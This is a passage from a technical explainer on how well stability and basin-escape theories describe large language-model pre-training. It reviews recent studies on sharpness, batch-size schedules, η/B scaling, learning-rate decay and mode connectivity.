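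The clearest gain in accuracy was in the best of the 20 runs at each setting. The best of 20 improves when results become more scattered, even if the average stays the same. If accuracies follow a Gaussian distribution, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the spread raises it by another 1.9 original standard deviations. Noisier training produced more scattered end points, so the improvement in the best run is weak evidence that a typical network from a flatter valley makes fewer errors.

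## How far do these models describe the training of large models?

The theory of linear stability applies reasonably well to large models. The escape laws and long-run occupation shares depend on assumptions that don't hold in large training runs, and hardly anyone has tested them at that scale. The clearest case is pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text.

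| Assumption of the escape models | What happens in pre-training | Conclusion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The landscape around the iterate is a fixed bowl | Curvature changes, and some directions curve downwards | One hovering radius and one residence time per basin |
| Noise is weak compared with the barriers | Learning rates are high for much of the run | The exponential escape laws |
| The run is long enough to reach a steady state | Training stops when the budget runs out | Long-run occupation shares |
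| The optimiser is plain SGD | Most runs use AdamW, gradient clipping and schedules | Dependence on the noise scale η/B alone |
| The run makes repeated passes over the data | The model sees most examples once | Noise that vanishes at a perfect fit |

### Where the parabola fails

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the bowl assumption in language models of up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss around a checkpoint with its local quadratic approximation and ran the optimiser on it. The optimiser diverged on the approximation at every learning rate tested, while the real training runs stayed stable.

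It diverged because some directions always had negative curvature, although weaker than the largest positive curvature. In such a direction, as at the top of a ridge, a = 1 − ηλ is above 1, so there is no hovering radius and the recursion predicts a quick exit. The real loss cannot fall without limit, so its curvature must change along the way.

When Cai and colleagues removed these directions, the approximation stayed bounded at the learning rate used in training but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Most runs were therefore close to linear instability. The exceptions were runs whose learning rate had decayed far enough or whose batches were below a certain size.

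Crossing the stability limit doesn't guarantee an exit either. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer with full-batch descent and found several eigenvalues 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η. In the earlier unstable well, where a was −1.1, the curvature was also 5 per cent above the limit, and the iterate left after about 47 steps. The transformer kept oscillating instead, and the curvature along the steps it took equalled 2/η.

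### From sharp to flat, and back

Zhou and colleagues tracked curvature in language models with 93 and 170 million parameters, trained with AdamW on filtered web text. Sharpness jumped after the first update and then fell steeply early in training. When they cut the learning-rate warm-up to 16 steps, the loss spiked and then stalled, because the rate was too high for the sharp region the model was still in. For peak rates between 2⁻¹¹ and 2⁻⁸, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak rate.

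Gradient noise probably doesn't cause this early move to flatter regions. Most of these runs used very large batches of 7.8 million tokens, and the spikes also appeared with small batches.

Sharpness can rise again later. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness after rescaling each direction as Adam does. In GPT-style models it fell during warm-up, stayed near the stability limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. They also used a measure that takes less computation, 2/η_c, where η_c is the lowest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. With it, they found progressive sharpening in OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

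Zhou and colleagues measured the ordinary Hessian, which may explain part of the difference. The late rise can happen without the optimiser moving to another basin, because a lower learning rate raises the limit 2/η and lets the model descend into sharper regions.

### Width against depth

To study the later part of training, Zhou and colleagues trained the 170-million-parameter model for 20,480 steps with batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. Small batches led to wider regions and large batches to lower loss. They explain this as a choice between basins, in which the long-run probability of basin i is proportional to exp(−F_i/τ), with

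F_i = L_i + (τ/2)·ln det H_i

Here L_i is the loss at minimum i, H_i is the Hessian of the loss there, and the temperature τ is proportional to η/B. This formula extends the earlier two-well formula to many wells and directions.

Suppose a deep basin's loss is 0.01 lower than a wide basin's, but its ln det H is 20 higher. The two basins are equally likely at τ = 0.001. At τ = 0.002 the wide basin is about 150 times as likely as the deep one, and at τ = 0.0005 the deep basin is about 22,000 times as likely.

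The formula suggests starting with small batches, which use fewer tokens per step, and switching to large ones late in training. Zhou and colleagues began with batches of 0.49 million tokens and quadrupled the batch size whenever progress slowed. A run whose batches grew to 7.8 million tokens used about a quarter of the data to reach nearly the same validation loss as one that used batches of that size throughout. The schedule also helped in GPT-2, in models of 270 and 530 million parameters, and with two other optimisers.

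They then checked whether only η/B matters, by changing the settings after 10 billion tokens:

| Change | Effect on η/B | Loss curve afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate divided by 16 | Divided by 16 | Nearly identical to the next two |
| Batch size multiplied by 16 | Divided by 16 | Nearly identical |
| Rate divided by 4, batch multiplied by 4 | Divided by 16 | Nearly identical |
| Learning rate divided by 4 | Divided by 4 | Different |

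This agrees better with η/B than with η/√B, which was derived earlier for Adam when noise dominates the gradient. Under the η/√B rule, the second and fourth changes should have matched. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) suggests why neither rule holds in general. In its model of a noisy quadratic loss, the learning rate should grow with √B in directions where curvature is low relative to noise, and with B in directions where curvature is high relative to noise.

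### A choice between basins, or movement within one?

Zhou and colleagues measured the loss along a line through a single iterate, in a random direction δ. At a distance α along the line, the curvature raises the loss by ½α²·Tr(H) on average, so a wide curve means that Tr(H), the sum of the curvatures, is small. Zhou and colleagues did not locate a second basin, a pass or a crossing.

The choice between basins is inferred from the formula, which assumes a learning rate close to zero and a run that has reached its steady state. The formula also treats the noise as a heat bath, but mini-batch noise in Dong's small transformers failed a test of this assumption. A preconditioner preserves the formula only if it is proportional to the inverse of the noise covariance. Adam instead divides each parameter's update by the square root of that parameter's average squared gradient. The integral that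 produces ln det H requires positive curvature in every direction, which the models of Cai and colleagues did not have at the points they tested.

Movement within one basin could produce the same measurements. In a bowl at temperature τ, noise raises the loss by τ/2 per direction, so dividing τ by 16 removes 15/16 of the added loss without the optimiser leaving the basin. Drift along a valley, or the lower stability limit with small batches, could explain the difference in width.

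One of Zhou and colleagues' own results supports this simpler account. In runs with the same number of steps, the loss curves ended on the same trajectory no matter when the batch size increased. If the small-batch phase had settled the model in a different basin, we would expect a late increase to leave a lasting difference. Equal loss doesn't prove that the basins were the same, but the researchers acknowledge that their theory cannot fully explain the result.

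### Seeing each example once

In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared training in one pass over the data with training in repeated passes. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-5m (five million synthetic images) and GPT-2-small on web text. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet, where ten passes over randomly altered images stood in for a single pass.

With repeated passes over the data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then levelled off at a higher loss than small ones. In one-pass training, large batches were consistently better than small ones after the same number of steps.

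They then increased the batch size partway through one-pass runs. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, although for GPT-2, unlike CIFAR-5m, that curve had to be shifted to later steps. Reducing the batch size had the opposite effect. Networks trained with different amounts of noise also computed similar functions once the noise was equalised. Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy runs follow roughly the same "golden path" as noiseless descent, although their weights may differ.

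One-pass training removes the usual reason for wanting a flat minimum, because the loss it minimises is already the loss on new data. But Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay, a form of regularisation, could still improve one-pass results.

The two studies report compatible measurements but interpret them differently. Both found that large batches reach a lower loss in the same number of steps, and that a small-batch run soon catches up after its batch size increases. A small batch can therefore keep the model in a wider region without giving it any lasting advantage in loss. Zhou and colleagues propose that noise determines which basin the model settles in, while Vyas and colleagues propose that runs with different batch sizes follow a shared path.

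Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, seem at first to contradict both. They trained a model with 30 million active parameters on 600 million tokens, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. Every optimiser they tried did best with the smallest batches, and even SGD without momentum was competitive at those sizes.

Part of the difference comes from tuning. Marek and colleagues adjusted Adam's β₂ so that its average of squared gradients covered the same number of tokens at every batch size. For a batch of one sequence, this raised β₂ to 0.9999. The larger difference is that they compared runs after equal numbers of tokens, so the small-batch runs took many more steps.

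They attribute the result to the efficiency of small batches far from a minimum, rather than to flat minima. The average gradient there is large compared with the noise, so a small-batch step is nearly as useful as a large-batch one and takes much less computation. They suggest that language models spend their whole training in this regime, because it is more efficient to train a larger model for less time than to train a smaller one to convergence. If so, residence-time laws don't apply, because the model never settles near a minimum.

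Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, give another reason to increase the batch size during training. They displaced the initial weights of OLMo-2 models by random amounts and measured the gradient noise. Its variance grew with distance from the starting point, and the fitted exponent was 0.98 in a 100-million-parameter model and 1.49 in a one-billion-parameter model. The noise may therefore strengthen during a run even when η/B is constant, although weights moved by training may behave differently from randomly displaced ones.

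They used this relation to set the batch size during pre-training:

| Study | What the compared runs had in common | Which batches gave the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vyas and colleagues | Number of steps | Large |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number of steps | Large |
| Marek and colleagues | Number of tokens | Small |
| Fazla and colleagues | Number of tokens | Growing, rather than fixed at either size |

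*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* traces much of the effect of batch size to a few steep directions. Its experiment increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through pre-training but kept small-batch updates in the sharpest 0.001 per cent of directions. This removed up to 59.5 per cent of the loss gap caused by the increase over the next 8 per cent of training, while doing the same in an equally small random set of directions barely helped. The local theory also gives steep directions a special role, but the experiment measured loss, not movement between basins.

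### Why a decaying learning rate can win

*Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proves that a decaying learning rate can avoid the exponential waiting times of a fixed one. The proof covers losses that are sums of separate terms, each depending on a small group of coordinates, possibly after a rotation. With a suitable decaying rate, SGD gets within ε of the lowest loss in d dimensions in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. With a fixed rate of order ε/d, the number of steps can grow exponentially with d.

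The fixed learning rate must be low enough for hovering to add little to the loss, but at such a low rate the iterate can hardly cross a barrier. With a decaying rate, strong noise early on carries most coordinates into their better wells. Each later phase starts from the favourable position reached in the previous one, so few crossings remain when the noise becomes weak.

To see the size of the effect, suppose each of the d coordinates has two wells, one 0.5 deeper than the other, with a barrier of 0.5 to leave the shallower one. Suppose also that we accept a total excess loss of about 1. At temperature T, fluctuation around the minimum adds T/2 per coordinate, so a fixed learning rate needs T = 2/d. A decaying learning rate only needs to pause at a temperature where no more than two coordinates are likely to be in the shallower well, before decaying further. The table gives Kramers' factor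 exp(ΔL/T) for both schedules.

| Coordinates d | T with a fixed rate | Waiting factor | T at the pause | Waiting factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.13 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.11 | 100 |

The theorem compares decay only with fixed rates as low as ε/d, and it assumes Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Going from continuous motion to SGD requires an extra technical assumption. The proof also requires the coordinates to separate, although the algorithm can run without information about how they do. In a neural network, by contrast, the effect of one weight depends on many others. The theorem is about reaching the lowest loss rather than the widest basin, so it supports decay as a way to optimise but doesn't show that decay finds flat minima.

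### A steady state inside one basin

A training run can appear to have settled when it has explored only the basin where it began. Li, Wang and Wang (2024) prove this in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* for networks with normalisation layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output.

In such a network the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector θ, so each gradient step makes the vector slightly longer. Weight decay of strength w shortens it by a fraction ηw per step. The two effects balance after about 1/(ηw) steps. Because only the direction of the weights matters, the effective learning rate is η/|θ|², which settles at a value proportional to √(ηw).

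The network's outputs reach a steady distribution in about 1/(ηw) steps. Leaving the basin takes far longer, because the escape time grows exponentially, with an exponent proportional to 1/√(ηw). With η = 0.1 and w = 0.0005, the outputs settle within roughly 20,000 steps, while the exponent in the escape time is 141 times a constant that depends on the landscape.

Li and colleagues show that, when ηw is small enough, the iterate stays in its starting basin for an exponentially long time with probability close to one. A levelled-off loss curve therefore doesn't show that the shares of different basins have reached their long-run values. Staying in one basin for this long would look much like the freezing of small networks. The proof uses a continuous approximation of SGD and assumes noise in every direction along the set of minima, so it doesn't establish that a particular language model behaves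 this way.

### Few bad minima, few escapes?

Large models may need few escapes because their landscapes contain few bad minima. In a deep linear network with squared error, every local minimum is global. Researchers have proved a weaker property for some very wide nonlinear networks. From any point above the lowest possible loss, some path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill.

Experiments on language models give some support. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) matched up the internal units of separately trained GPT-2 models and joined the models by a path with one bend. On one text collection, the barrier was about 0.05, compared with about 0.4 for an earlier method. But the paper also proves that in narrow networks the set of perfect solutions can split into disconnected parts, and that different optimisers can end up in different parts.

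Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that a landscape without bad minima can still be very hard to descend. They study tree tensor networks, which extend deep linear networks by multiplying signals together at the branches of a tree. If such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global. These networks can represent parity functions, which test whether a chosen set of binary inputs contains an odd number of ones. But gradient descent cannot learn parity functions in general in a polynomial number of steps.

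A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss need not involve a barrier, because the obstacle can be an almost perfectly flat saddle point. Suppose the loss falls as −xᵏ/k with distance x from the saddle, so that noiseless descent moves at speed xᵏ⁻¹. Starting from x = 0.01, the time to reach x = 1 is about 5 for k = 2, 5,000 for k = 4 and 25 million for k = 6. For parity with n inputs, Furman and colleagues prove that k is at least n/2 at a saddle where the network has learned half the problem.

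Some ordinary nonlinear networks have bad local minima, so none of these proofs establishes whether language models have them. Even without bad minima, drift or instability could favour some minima over others.

Farid reviews the competing escape laws and notes that nobody has measured which holds in language-model pre-training. Farid's own escape experiments are about text generation, where a trained model gets out of a loop of repeated phrases while its weights stay fixed.
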